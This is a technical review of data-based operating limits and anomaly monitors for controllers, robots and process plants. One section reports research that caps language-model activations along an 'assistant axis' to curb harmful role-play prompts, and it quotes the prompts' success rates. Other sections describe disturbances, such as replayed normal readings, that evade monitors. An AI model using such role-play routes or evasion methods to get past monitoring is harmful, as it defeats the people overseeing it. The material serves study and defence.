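Ramadan and colleagues then used a standard method to calculate the best controller for that linear model. In one run, it gave $u=-0.50x_1-2.03x_2$. When $x_1$ is high, this controller brings it down by pushing $x_2$ well below zero. But the squared term in the real system pushes $x_1$ up whether $x_2$ is positive or negative. Without noise, and once $x_2$ has settled, these numbers imply that $x_1$ grows without limit when it exceeds about 9, compared with about 450 under the original controller.

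The remedy adds a penalty for any difference between the spread of states expected under the new controller and the spread in the recordings. A fuller version also compares the commands and their correlations with the states. The researchers tested this version on a second system, in which the effect of a command depends on $x_1$. The factor 0.1 multiplying $u$ becomes $0.1+\tfrac{1}{9}\tanh x_1$, so a command acts about twice as strongly when $x_1$ is high and has the opposite effect when $x_1$ is below about −1.5.

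The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which both variables stayed within 50 of zero for 2,000 steps.

| Penalty | First system | Second system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.4% | 15.1% |
| States, weight 20 | 83.7% | 45.5% |
| States, weight 100 | 93.2% | not tested |
| States, weight 1,000 | 98.5% | 43.9% |
| States and commands | not tested | 99.7% |

On the second system, even a very heavy penalty on the states left more than half the runs unstable. This is good evidence for including commands in an operating zone. But in one run the controller behind the 99.7% was $u=-0.19x_1-8.5x_2$, which is nearly the original, and much of its stability came from how little it had changed.

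The same group extended the idea to predictive control. Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu (2025), in *Floodgates up to contain the DeePC and limit extrapolation*, start from data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which makes predictions by combining stretches of recorded data instead of fitting a model first. These combinations are accurate only if the system is roughly linear. The researchers add a penalty for every step $k$ of the plan:

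$$\text{usual cost}+\gamma\sum_k d_M^2(\psi_k).$$

Here $\psi_k$ holds the latest commands and measurements at step $k$, and $d_M^2$, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is T² with every component kept. Since some directions may have almost no variance, the method adds a small constant to the variances before dividing by them. Another version of the penalty, $\max\{0,\,d_M^2-d^*\}$, is zero inside an ellipsoid of a chosen size and starts to rise at its edge, much like a zone with a soft boundary.

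They used the second system again, with less noise, and let the controllers measure only $x_2$. In each of 100 repetitions, they recorded 200 samples and then ran each controller for 100 steps. Ordinary DeePC became unstable in every run, while the penalised version with $\gamma=5$ became unstable in 2% of them.

Ramadan and colleagues designed this small system to show what can go wrong, so the result doesn't indicate how often DeePC fails on real machines. Because the 2025 paper reports only stability, it is unclear whether the penalised controller performed any better than the simple one that produced the data.

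### Familiar states with no familiar way out

A limit on T² can fail even if the controller applies it to every step of its plan. For Gaussian data, and with every component kept, T² is equivalent to probability density:

$$-\log P=\tfrac{1}{2}T^2+\text{constant}.$$

A T² limit therefore accepts states where recorded data are dense enough. But a machine in such a state may be unable to avoid a region of sparse data later. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) compares this to a drone flying straight towards a tree. The drone's position can still be free of obstacles when it is too close to turn away.

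Planning further ahead does not fully solve the problem. For a plan of any length, Kang and colleagues construct a data set in which the controller meets the density limit at every planned step and then has to enter a sparse region just after the plan ends. Long plans also take more computing time and accumulate prediction errors. Learned controllers of this kind typically plan only 10 or 20 steps ahead.

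Their solution, the Lyapunov density model (LDM), measures how familiar the machine's situation can remain over its whole future:

$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\ldots}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ \big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the command, and $P$ is the density of the recorded data. The maximum corresponds to the least familiar moment in a possible future, and the minimum corresponds to the later commands that make this moment as familiar as possible. The name refers to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system will stay near a resting point.

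Suppose the controller requires a density of at least 0.1. One command has a density of 0.4 but leads to states where no command has a density above 0.01. Another has a density of 0.2, and the controller can repeat it indefinitely. A density limit accepts both commands. The LDM rejects the first because it assigns that command its worst future density, 0.01.

To calculate $G$, the software starts with $-\log P$ and repeatedly applies

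$$G(s,a)\leftarrow\max\big\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'}G(s',a')\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Each pass takes one more future step into account. For a small system the software can do this on a grid, but larger ones require a neural network trained on the recordings.

Whether a controller can stay inside the region depends heavily on how engineers collected the data. Kang and colleagues give the example of a simulated system that spirals outwards unless a controller acts. If the data come from random commands, the system can remain where the data are dense only in a very small region near the centre, whereas with data from a stabilising controller it can remain in most of the dense region. A PCA zone fitted to a well-controlled machine may therefore be easier to stay inside than one fitted to random tests, but engineers cannot tell this from the zone's shape.

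The researchers tested Lyapunov density models (LDMs) on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. The planner without a limit rarely succeeded. A density limit helped, as did a limit on the disagreement among several models, but the LDM gave the best median performance on all three tasks. Each method had five training runs per task. The main comparison used the best threshold found for each method, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance. The LDM also performed best when the researchers summed the results over a range of thresholds.

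The guarantee holds exactly only if $G$ is exact and the machine is deterministic. An LDM learned from data can be wrong in unfamiliar states. Kang and colleagues prove that a weaker guarantee holds despite such errors, though in its general form it becomes weaker over longer time horizons.

Later work has pursued similar aims with barrier functions, which rule out forbidden states and states that inevitably lead to them. *In-distribution barrier functions* (2023) covers filters that keep a learned controller away from out-of-distribution states. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) both cite it.

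### What the restriction costs

A controller confined to past data can only run a system much as it was run before. If operators always ran a boiler at 60% pressure, the limits may exclude 50%, even if that would be safer and cheaper. The hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold and hopped to its target with a moderate one. In the extreme case, with a strict threshold, it stood still, which kept it close to the data but meant it never reached its target.

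A more serious objection is that a limit based on training data could prevent recovery in an emergency. Robertson and Manghwani's quadcopter recovered from some falls by flying upside down. A limit fitted to ordinary flights would rule out that manoeuvre, and if the drone had already tipped over, it might block every available command. A Lyapunov density model would not help either, because it measures how close the drone can stay to its training data, not whether it will survive.

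Unlike a hard limit, a soft penalty lets the controller leave the region its training data cover to avoid a crash. With a weight of 5, a step whose squared distance from the data is 25 incurs a penalty of 125. A controller that counts a crash as 1,000 would accept that penalty to avoid one. But it must first predict that the manoeuvre will work, and its model is least reliable outside that region.

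The weight is also hard to choose. In one of Laurí Pla's earlier examples, weights of 10 on T² and 1 on SPE kept both indicators near their limits. He and his colleagues still prefer hard limits, because no weight ensures valid predictions in every situation. They suggest moving the limit outwards to allow a known amount of extrapolation, since predictions usually get worse gradually.

Ramadan and colleagues propose deliberate exploration. Engineers start with a heavy penalty and reduce it gradually while they watch for trouble. They change targets slowly and add small random variations to the commands so that the new recordings remain informative. Each stage extends the region the data cover, and engineers can then refit the model. This seems sensible for a boiler, which they can observe for weeks. It is much less useful for emergencies that nobody would cause on purpose, where simulation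 is the more practical source of data.

If a machine already has a fallback controller, it may be best to apply the limit only to the learned controller. The fallback could then use manoeuvres that don't resemble past operation, provided that engineers have verified them by some other means.

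## Can zones be drawn around a network's internal activity?

A robot arm that follows written instructions gets most of its information from cameras. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and switching on a lamp can change nearly all of them without making the task harder. If the zones are fitted to the pixels, the lamp could move the image much further from its usual zone than a cup slipping in the gripper would. An alternative is to fit the zones to the network's activations, which are the outputs of its neurons.

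### From activations to clusters

One recipe combines PCA with k-means clustering:

1. Record the activations of one layer at every step of many successful runs.
2. Use PCA to reduce each recording to a few scores.
3. Choose a number of clusters $K$ and let k-means place their centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres settle.
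4. During operation, project the new activations $h$ onto the same components and measure the distance to the nearest centre $\mu_k$:

$$d(h)=\min_{k=1,\ldots,K}\lVert P(h)-\mu_k\rVert .$$

5. Raise an alarm if this distance exceeds a limit taken from other successful runs.

Each zone is a ball around a centre. Unlike T², the distance does not account for how much normal data vary in each direction. Suppose scores within a cluster have a standard deviation of 5 on the first component and 0.5 on the second. A point 4 units from the centre along the second component is eight standard deviations away, yet it is measured as closer than a point 5 units away along the first, which is only one standard deviation. The method also has no counterpart to SPE, so it cannot detect movement out of the retained subspace.

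Activations reflect how the network interprets an image. If the network has learned to ignore lighting, the lamp should barely change the activations in its later layers, while an ordinary-looking image that the network has trouble interpreting may produce an unusual pattern. But the monitor can miss the network's own mistakes. If the network mistakes a glass door for open space, its activations may look just like those for open space.

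The main drawback is that the axes no longer correspond to named sensors. On the drone, a contribution plot could point to the motor current, but here the tallest bar might be for neuron 1,713, which gives an operator nothing to inspect. Dario and colleagues describe rules based on neuron values or layer activations as opaque and uninformative for system safety. The axes are also specific to one version of the network, so engineers have to refit the zones after retraining it.

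### The original robot detector

The PCA-and-k-means detector comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*. They wanted a few people to supervise many robots. Because the robots' control network was regularly retrained, the detector used activations from a separate world model, which had learned to reconstruct camera images and predict how the scene would develop. They kept the world model fixed, so the PCA axes stayed the same when the controller changed. But this meant the detector used the world model's activations, not the controller's, to measure how familiar the scene was.

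Liu and colleagues fitted separate clusters for each task. While a robot worked, the world model generated several possible futures, and the detector averaged the distances from the predicted states to their nearest cluster centres. It could therefore alert a person before the robot reached an unfamiliar state, and the person then decided whether to take over.

The limit was a percentile of the distances in held-out data, and it was meant to loosen as the robot improved. If $r$ is the share of the work that the robot does without help, the percentile is

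$$\theta = 95.2-17.7\,e^{-3.2r}.$$

This gives the 77.5th percentile for a task that people do entirely, the 91.6th when the robot does half, and the 94.5th when it works alone. The paper prints the formula with the human share in place of $r$, which would make the limit loosest for the worst tasks. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's stated aim, and the paper plots the curve against the robot's share.

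Even the loosest limit excludes more than 5% of the held-out states. That would be too many for an emergency stop, but it may be acceptable for an alarm that only alerts someone to look. With human help, the complete system succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on average. It also included a classifier trained on the moments before earlier human interventions, so the success rate doesn't show how much the PCA clusters contributed.

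### How well it detects failures

*SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced failure detectors for robots that take images and instructions, included the detector among its baselines. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector on three networks that control such robots: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. The robots succeeded in 40% to 84% of their runs, depending on the network and the tasks.

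The simulated tests used two collections of ten tasks, LIBERO-10 and VLABench. In each of three repetitions, the researchers trained the detectors on 210 runs of seven tasks, then tested them on new runs of those tasks and on the three tasks left out. They also ran tests on a real arm, using four tasks with cubes and four with kitchen objects, and left one task from each group out of training.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers used conformal calibration to set the limits to allow false alarms in 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs, and averaged the results. The table gives balanced accuracy on seen and unseen tasks.

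| Network and tasks | PCA and k-means | Mahalanobis distance | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.71 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
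| π0.5, real kitchen | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.97 / 0.97 |

PCA with k-means did little better than guessing in most settings. It matched the Mahalanobis distance only on VLABench. A score of 0.47 on an unseen real-robot task is not meaningfully worse than chance, because each of these tasks had only 40 test runs. Detectors that sampled ten actions at each step and measured how much they differed scored between 0.49 and 0.73 in simulation.

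SAFE-MLP is a small network that reads the activations at each step and adds up its failure scores. Hide-and-Seek, which Park and colleagues propose, uses a network with memory and can be trained without labels for when each failure began. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. Within a failed run, it also pushes the average score after the sharpest jump above the average before it.

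Both networks used the same activations as the PCA detector, so the activations did contain information about failure. The directions that PCA keeps may mostly reflect which task the arm is doing and its progress through that task. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction and accounts for the variance along each one, which may be why it scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons.

Another likely cause is how the researchers adapted the detector to use failed runs. They fitted one set of clusters to successful runs and another to failed ones, and used the difference between the two distances as the score:

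$$s=d_{\text{success}}(h)-d_{\text{failure}}(h).$$

The failed set included every moment of every failed run. On LIBERO-10, failures began on average 40% of the way through a run for OpenVLA and 48% for π0, so much of the "failed" data came from normal operation. The Mahalanobis detector had the same problem. On an unseen task, both sets of clusters may be far away, and the difference in distance is then weak evidence of whether the run is going well.

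The result is therefore stronger evidence against the simple method than against the original robot system, which it did not test. That system used a separate world model, clusters for each task and predictions of the future. PCA usually has the advantage of needing no examples of faults, but this matters little with robots that fail this often.

A high balanced accuracy doesn't mean that the alarm comes in time, because an alarm at any point in a failed run counts as correct. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, criticise earlier evaluations for rarely checking whether the alarm comes before the failure. Park and colleagues checked this for some detectors, using failure times that the AI model GPT-5.2 marked in the videos. Human raters agreed with 91% of a sample of these judgements.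 Among the failures it detected, Hide-and-Seek raised its alarm on average 2% to 8% of a run's length before the failure began. SAFE-MLP was late in three of four settings, by 27% of the run's length in one of them.

Podolinsky and colleagues train their own detector only on the part of a failed run before the failure, and set its limit to control false alarms and missed early warnings together. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run that met their certification test. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with at most 21% for the other detectors.

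Failure scores can also guide the controller. Park and colleagues had π0 propose several short sequences of movements at each decision and carry out the one with the lowest failure score. This raised its success rate on held-out test runs from 83.4% to 87.4%. PCA distances could be used to rank actions in the same way, but the results above suggest the rankings would often be poor.

### A limit enforced inside a language model

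Software can also change the activations to keep them within a limit. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this with language models, which produce text instead of controlling a machine. They wanted to keep chatbots in their usual role as helpful assistants.

In one study, researchers had three openly available models answer 240 questions while playing 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They averaged the activations for each character and ran PCA on the averages. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance, depending on the model. On the first component, evaluators and consultants were at one end and ghosts and bards were at the other. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour was close to the consultants' end.

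For the limit itself, Lu and colleagues used a direction $v$ that runs from the average of the played characters to the ordinary assistant. It is similar to the first component and worked equally well. They recommend it because the first component of another model might describe something else. At each chosen layer, the software applies

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h^\top v-\tau,\,0),$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest permitted score along $v$. If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5, a score of 3 rises to 5 and a score of 7 stays the same. Movement perpendicular to $v$ is unaffected.

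The best floor was the 25th percentile of scores in recordings that mixed ordinary answers with role-play. The average ordinary answer scores close to this floor, so the cap probably adjusts many ordinary answers as well as rare extremes. Lu and colleagues applied the cap to eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% when prompts told the models to play harmful characters. The models did no worse on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, such prompts had worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor using the same tests, so the cap may do less well on new ones.

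The score along this direction is only a rough guide to harm. Its correlation with the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 across models. Lu and colleagues note that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

A floor set in one language can also be wrong in another. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They compared each language's direction with the English one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while the similarity between two independent English runs was 0.97.

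With the floor set from English data, Yoo and colleagues found that the model's average ordinary state was above the floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The cap would therefore change normal behaviour in all 30, most of all in languages with little text online. Because a single boundary is being applied to several operating modes, they suggest setting a separate floor for each language. They did not measure how the cap changes the model's answers.

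The direction transferred across languages better than the floor did. In nine languages, pushing the network's activity strongly towards the assistant reduced harmful answers about equally whether the push followed the English direction or that language's own direction.

### Can a person check what a direction means?

An engineer could tell what each component meant in Qin's boiler from its weights on fuel, steam, air and oxygen, but interpreting a component of activations takes indirect evidence. Lu and colleagues could interpret their first component because every point in the data was a named character. They also tested this interpretation by pushing the activations along the closely related direction $v$. When they pushed away from the assistant, Qwen stopped introducing itself as a language model and claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo.

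The later components were less clear. In Qwen and Llama, the second seemed to run from collective beings such as swarms to individual people, but in Gemma it seemed to run from informal to systematic characters. The paper's labels for the third all have question marks. The persona components also explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. A zone built on them would leave out most of what the network was doing, and many of its axes would have no reliable name.

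An engineer could check a robot's components in a similar way. They would collect the video frames with the highest and lowest scores on a component, propose a name for it, and test whether the name predicts what new frames with extreme scores look like. They could then push the activations along the component in a simulator to see whether the arm behaves as the name implies. A component can pass all these checks and still be useless as a safety bound. For example, a component that separates "reaching" from "lifting" might be easy to recognise but not indicate whether the grasp is secure.

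It may be more practical to have the monitor produce something a person can check than to keep trying to name the axes. The detector by Podolinsky and colleagues also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or a failed placement. The prediction suggests what to correct, and an operator can compare it with the video. On unseen tasks, the true type was among the detector's top three guesses up to 44% more often than with a baseline built from the most common types. But a detector like this must learn from labelled failures, and the researchers' dataset contains 3,180 annotated runs.

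## Which out-of-distribution states does a linear projection miss?

PCA did poorly at detecting robot failures from a network's activity, and a PCA monitor fitted to sensor readings also misses some faults. It misses many of them because its boundary is convex, so it accepts every state on a straight line between two accepted states, even if the machine never occupies that state in normal operation. It misses others because readings from many other sensors obscure them, because it checks each moment separately, or because engineers fitted it to flawed data.

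### Curved data

When a pump's piston moves steadily back and forth, a plot of its position against its velocity, with both scaled to the same range, is a circle. The centre of the circle represents a piston stopped mid-stroke, which never happens in normal running and would probably mean that the pump has seized.

If the circle has a radius of 1, each coordinate has an average of 0 and a variance of ½, and the two are uncorrelated. With both components kept,

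$$T^2=\frac{x^2+y^2}{1/2},$$

which is 2 for every normal reading and 0 for the seized piston. The monitor therefore ranks the seized pump as the most normal state of all. The Gaussian 99% limit of 9.21 accepts everything out to 2.15 times the radius of the circle. A percentile limit, just above 2, would remove that outer margin but would not put a hole in the middle. Keeping only one component doesn't help either, because the centre then has a T² and an SPE of 0.

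Data from controlled machines may often lie on a curved surface. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) suggests that PCA should work well when normal data lie on a flat surface, but that the feedback loops in the Tennessee Eastman process probably put its data on a curved one.

Kernel PCA handles curvature by adding new variables computed from the old ones and running PCA on the enlarged set. For the piston, squares are enough. Every normal reading satisfies $x^2+y^2=1$, so the normal readings lie on a straight line when plotted with $x^2$ and $y^2$ as coordinates. The seized piston's reading is at the centre of the circle, where both squares are 0, so it falls off that line. With the variables $x^2$, $\sqrt2\,xy$ and $y^2$ and two components kept, SPE is 0 for every normal reading and 0.5 for the seized piston. T² is still 0 for the seized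 piston, so a kernel monitor also needs both charts.

With forty sensors, the list of squares and products becomes long. Kernel PCA avoids writing it out, because the calculation needs only the inner products between pairs of samples, and a formula called a kernel gives these directly. For the three variables above, the kernel is $(a\cdot b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are two samples. A more common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

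$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which corresponds to infinitely many new variables. The engineer has to choose the width $\sigma$. If it is very large, the method behaves much like ordinary PCA. If it is very small, the monitor accepts only states close to a recorded sample and raises false alarms everywhere else.

An autoencoder learns the curve instead. For the piston, it could compress each reading to one number, roughly the position around the circle, and turn that number back into a point on the circle. It would then reconstruct the centre as a point one radius away, which is a large error. But any continuous one-number code gives some pair of opposite points on the circle the same value, so the network reconstructs at least one of them as badly as the centre. Training can confine these large errors to a small arc of the circle, but normal readings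 there will cause false alarms. With a code of two numbers, the network can copy its input, so it may reconstruct the centre perfectly.

The third remedy is to cover the curve with several small PCA zones. If an engineer cuts the circle into eight equal arcs, each arc is nearly straight. With noise-free readings, the centre is about 43 standard deviations from each zone in its thin direction. Using several zones keeps the boundaries readable but requires more data.

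### What nonlinear methods gain on a standard test

Most comparisons use a shared set of about 20 simulated faults in the Tennessee Eastman process. In *Learnable Faster Kernel-PCA for Nonlinear Fault Detection*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared kernel PCA with an autoencoder and with a combination of the two, in which a network learns the new variables and one of its layers performs the PCA step. They showed that this combination is equivalent to kernel PCA with a learned kernel. They trained each detector on 1,168 normal samples of 33 variables and set the limits at 99%.

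| Detector | Faulty samples detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel PCA | 92.6% | 3.7% |
| Autoencoder | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| Autoencoder with PCA layer | 93.8% | 1.4% |

These are averages over 18 of the 21 faults. The combination's main advantage is fewer false alarms. In the normal period before one fault, kernel PCA raised an alarm on 30% of samples and the combination on 5%. The study didn't include a plain PCA monitor, so it can't show how much any of the three gained from handling curvature.

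Ren and colleagues left three faults out of the averages because every method failed on them. One was random variation in the temperature of feed D. Kernel PCA raised alarms on 9% of the samples with this fault and on 22.5% of the normal samples before it.

*Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* reports more success in detecting a sudden change in the D feed's temperature. Plain PCA missed this fault however many components it kept, though it easily caught a change in the ratio of two other feeds. Kernel PCA with one kernel width for all variables also missed the temperature change. The monitor caught it only when each of the 52 variables had its own kernel. The plant has no sensor for that temperature, so the monitor has to detect the change through its indirect effects, for instance in the stripper, a column that purifies the product.

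Finding the 52 widths took at most four minutes on a laptop, but it required recordings of the fault, which plain PCA does not need. In a fairer test, the researchers tuned the widths on the two faults above and then tried the monitor on two others. It caught both but did less well on random variation in the D feed's temperature, which resembles one of the tuning faults. The paper shows these results as charts, without detection or false-alarm rates.

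A more recent comparison suggests that curvature is not always the main obstacle. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) tested a PCA variant, an autoencoder and two simpler methods on 17 Tennessee Eastman faults. One simpler method puts a limit of three standard deviations on each sensor. The other predicts each variable from the rest by linear regression and adds up the errors. The table gives the methods' accuracy on five of the faults.

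| Fault | Sensor limits | PCA variant | Autoencoder | Linear regressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of A feed | 87.1% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 99.7% |
| Condenser cooling water temperature | 41.0% | 16.4% | 65.7% | 99.7% |
| C feed temperature | 49.3% | 19.1% | 19.5% | 66.1% |
| Reactor cooling water temperature, random | 72.3% | 48.1% | 51.9% | 69.8% |
| Unknown (fault 19) | 42.3% | 8.9% | 10.4% | 69.4% |

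The autoencoder was within about four percentage points of the PCA variant on 15 of the 17 faults. The regressions beat both on every fault, although they are also linear. They may do better because they check each variable separately, whereas SPE combines the errors from all variables into one total, where a small error that indicates a fault can go unnoticed.

The simple sensor limits also beat the PCA variant on all 17 faults. But Ammar Khodja and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, and limits of three standard deviations on 53 independent sensors would flag about 13% of normal samples. Accuracy also counts both missed faults and false alarms. The first three methods reach only 85% to 87% accuracy when the A feed is lost. Kernel PCA detected that fault in every sample in Ren and colleagues' study, so something other than missed faults may be lowering the scores. Islam and Carden cite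 an earlier study in which autoencoders did outperform PCA on this process.

### Discarded and diluted directions

Operators like to watch a plot of the first two scores that shows the machine as a dot moving among its zones. This plot cannot show changes perpendicular to the retained subspace, such as the drone's jammed propeller, so operators also need the SPE chart, with its own limit. In tests by Ren and colleagues, kernel PCA's T² chart flagged 33% of the faulty samples when the condenser's cooling water changed temperature, while its SPE chart flagged all of them. T² did better on fault 19, flagging 91.5% of the samples compared with 24% for SPE.

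SPE also becomes less sensitive as the number of discarded directions grows. If there are 100 and normal readings have a variance of 1 in each, SPE averages 100 and its 99% limit is about 136. A fault that shifts one direction by four standard deviations adds $4^2=16$. This raises the average only to 116, so the monitor flags about 11% of the faulty samples.

An engineer could give each of the 100 directions its own limit instead. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, each limit has to be 3.89 standard deviations, and the monitor flags about 54% of the faulty samples. But if the same total shift is divided equally among all 100 directions, separate limits catch about 2.5% of the faulty samples, while SPE still catches 11%. It seems sensible to use both, or to calculate SPE separately for each part of the machine.

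Averaging readings over time also helps detect a persistent fault, because it reduces the noise but not the shift. With ten independent readings, the expected SPE rises from 116 to 260 in units of the smaller noise, well above the limit. However, averaging delays the alarm, and the gain would usually be smaller on a real machine because successive readings are rarely independent.

*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* creates this difficulty in its test by running ten copies of the Tennessee Eastman simulator as one large plant and putting each fault into only one copy.

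### New combinations of familiar movements

Suppose a drone's recorded flights include height changes and turns, but never both at once. The first component measures climbing, the second measures turning, and the recorded scores are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) in equal numbers. The two scores are uncorrelated, with a variance of 2 each. A fast climb during a sharp turn has scores of (2, 2) and a T² of 4, well below the Gaussian limit of 9.21. Its SPE is 0 because the point is in the retained subspace, so neither statistic flags it.

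All the recorded states have a T² of 2, so a percentile limit would catch this manoeuvre. It would miss a gentler combination such as (1, 1), which has a T² of 1 and so looks more normal than any recorded state. PCA makes the scores uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and T² ignores any dependence that remains. The remedies are similar to those for the circle. Four small zones or a kernel method with a narrow enough width would exclude the combinations.

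A fault that keeps the usual relations between sensors can still be easy to detect if it is large enough. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) added artificial disturbances to simulated Tennessee Eastman data and to recordings from a real liquid-sodium test loop with 143 measured channels. One disturbance moved linked channels together so that the physical relations between them still held. At the second of four severity levels, with false alarms limited to 0.1% of samples, the best of four classical detectors flagged essentially every disturbed sample on both systems. The four include T² and PCA reconstruction error, but the summary does not specify which detector was best.

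### Order and timing

A PCA monitor that checks each sample separately does not use the order of the samples. It therefore cannot distinguish a valve that opens over ten minutes from one that flips open and shut, as long as every individual position is normal.

Dynamic PCA adds earlier readings to each sample:

$$\tilde x_t=\big(x_t,\;x_{t-1},\;\ldots,\;x_{t-l}\big),$$

where $l$ is the number of time lags. The rest of the method stays the same. Take a single temperature sensor whose successive readings have a correlation of 0.9. With one lag, the pair (present reading, previous reading) behaves exactly like the drone's motor current and rotor speed. A jump from −1.5 to 1.5 gives an SPE of 4.5 against a limit of 0.66, although each reading alone is ordinary.

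Dynamic PCA can also miss a frozen sensor. In the example, a sensor that freezes at 1 produces the pair (1, 1) repeatedly, with an SPE of exactly 0. Real readings always fluctuate a little, so an SPE that stays at 0 is suspicious, but a monitor with only an upper limit will not flag it. Blakely found a related weakness in a detector that measures how fast channels change. It ranked channels stuck at an abnormal value as less suspicious than healthy ones.

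Time lags also multiply the size of the model. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) used eight lags for Tennessee Eastman, which covers 24 minutes at one sample every three minutes. With 52 variables, each row would have 468 entries, and the number of variances and covariances would rise from 1,378 to 109,746. The study tested several approximations to kernel PCA that need less computation, and tuned them for the highest detection rate with false alarms below 5%. The version with time lags gave the most accurate detection in most fault scenarios.

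Some changes in timing escape all of these methods. In one of Blakely's disturbances, an attacker replaces the live readings with an earlier stretch of normal ones. No detector family flagged a measurable share of these samples on either system at the 0.1% false-alarm rate. Even a long window contains only real, normal readings, except where the replay joins the live data. Detecting the replay requires a signal that the old recording cannot contain, such as the plant's response to a small random change in a command. An artificial oscillation in flow was almost as hard to detect on the real loop, where no family flagged more than 6% of the samples, although the classical detectors caught it completely in the simulator.

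*Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* describes a different way to track change over time, which treats a day of readings as a greyscale picture with one row per sensor and one column per minute. The method keeps only the cells darker than some threshold and calculates their Euler characteristic, the number of separate patches minus the number of holes in them. Repeating this for many thresholds produces a curve for each day, and a small neural network learns how fast the curve changes. A high predicted rate of change indicates an event.

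The comparison of this method with PCA used 63 days of data from a real plant that makes ethylene and propylene. The data included six kinds of event, identified from plant records and by experts. PCA, an autoencoder and another network that models change over time clearly showed only the shutdown and the start-up. The topological method's output also peaked at the four minor events, which were unusually high and low temperatures in a cooling unit, a cut in production and a rapid change in the production rate.

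This result should be treated with caution because the paper sets no alarm limits and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so a reader can only compare peaks on a plot. PCA was also at a disadvantage because the researchers calculated one error for each day-long window. The low-temperature event lasted 40 minutes, less than 3% of a window, and a monitor that checked every minute might have detected it.

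The researchers also report that the peaks matched events in a second recording of 62 days. By their description, the network received only the first window and then ran forward without further data, so its input contained no information about the later events. Either the description is incomplete or the peaks matched by chance. The method is also somewhat harder to interpret, since a change in the number of holes doesn't show which sensor is involved.

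### Faults in the fitting

A monitor can also miss faults because of how engineers prepared the data. Standardising keeps the choice of units from determining which sensor matters most, but it causes problems with sensors whose readings hardly changed during recording. If a valve stayed near 50% with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, a harmless move to 51% counts as 100 standard deviations. If the valve did not move at all, standardising divides by zero. Engineers often delete such a column, which leaves the monitor with no information about that valve, even though movement in a normally fixed valve may be the clearest sign of trouble. A simple separate limit on the valve's position avoids this.

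Outliers in the training data can rotate the principal components as well as widen the boundary. Suppose 100 normal readings of the drone's motor current and rotor speed have a correlation of 0.9, and one faulty reading of (10, −10) is added. The correlation falls to about −0.05, and the first component now points in the direction in which current rises while speed falls. For the jammed propeller at (2, −2), the new SPE is 0 and T² is about 3.5, so the monitor no longer detects the fault.

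Robust versions of PCA reduce this effect, for instance by using absolute values instead of squares, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. The evidence for them in fault detection is mixed. *Quantum Annealing for Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2025) added outliers to Tennessee Eastman data and monitored SPE. A robust method beat ordinary PCA only when the false-alarm rate was above 20%, which is too high for use in a control room. Effort is probably better spent on finding and removing bad samples before fitting.

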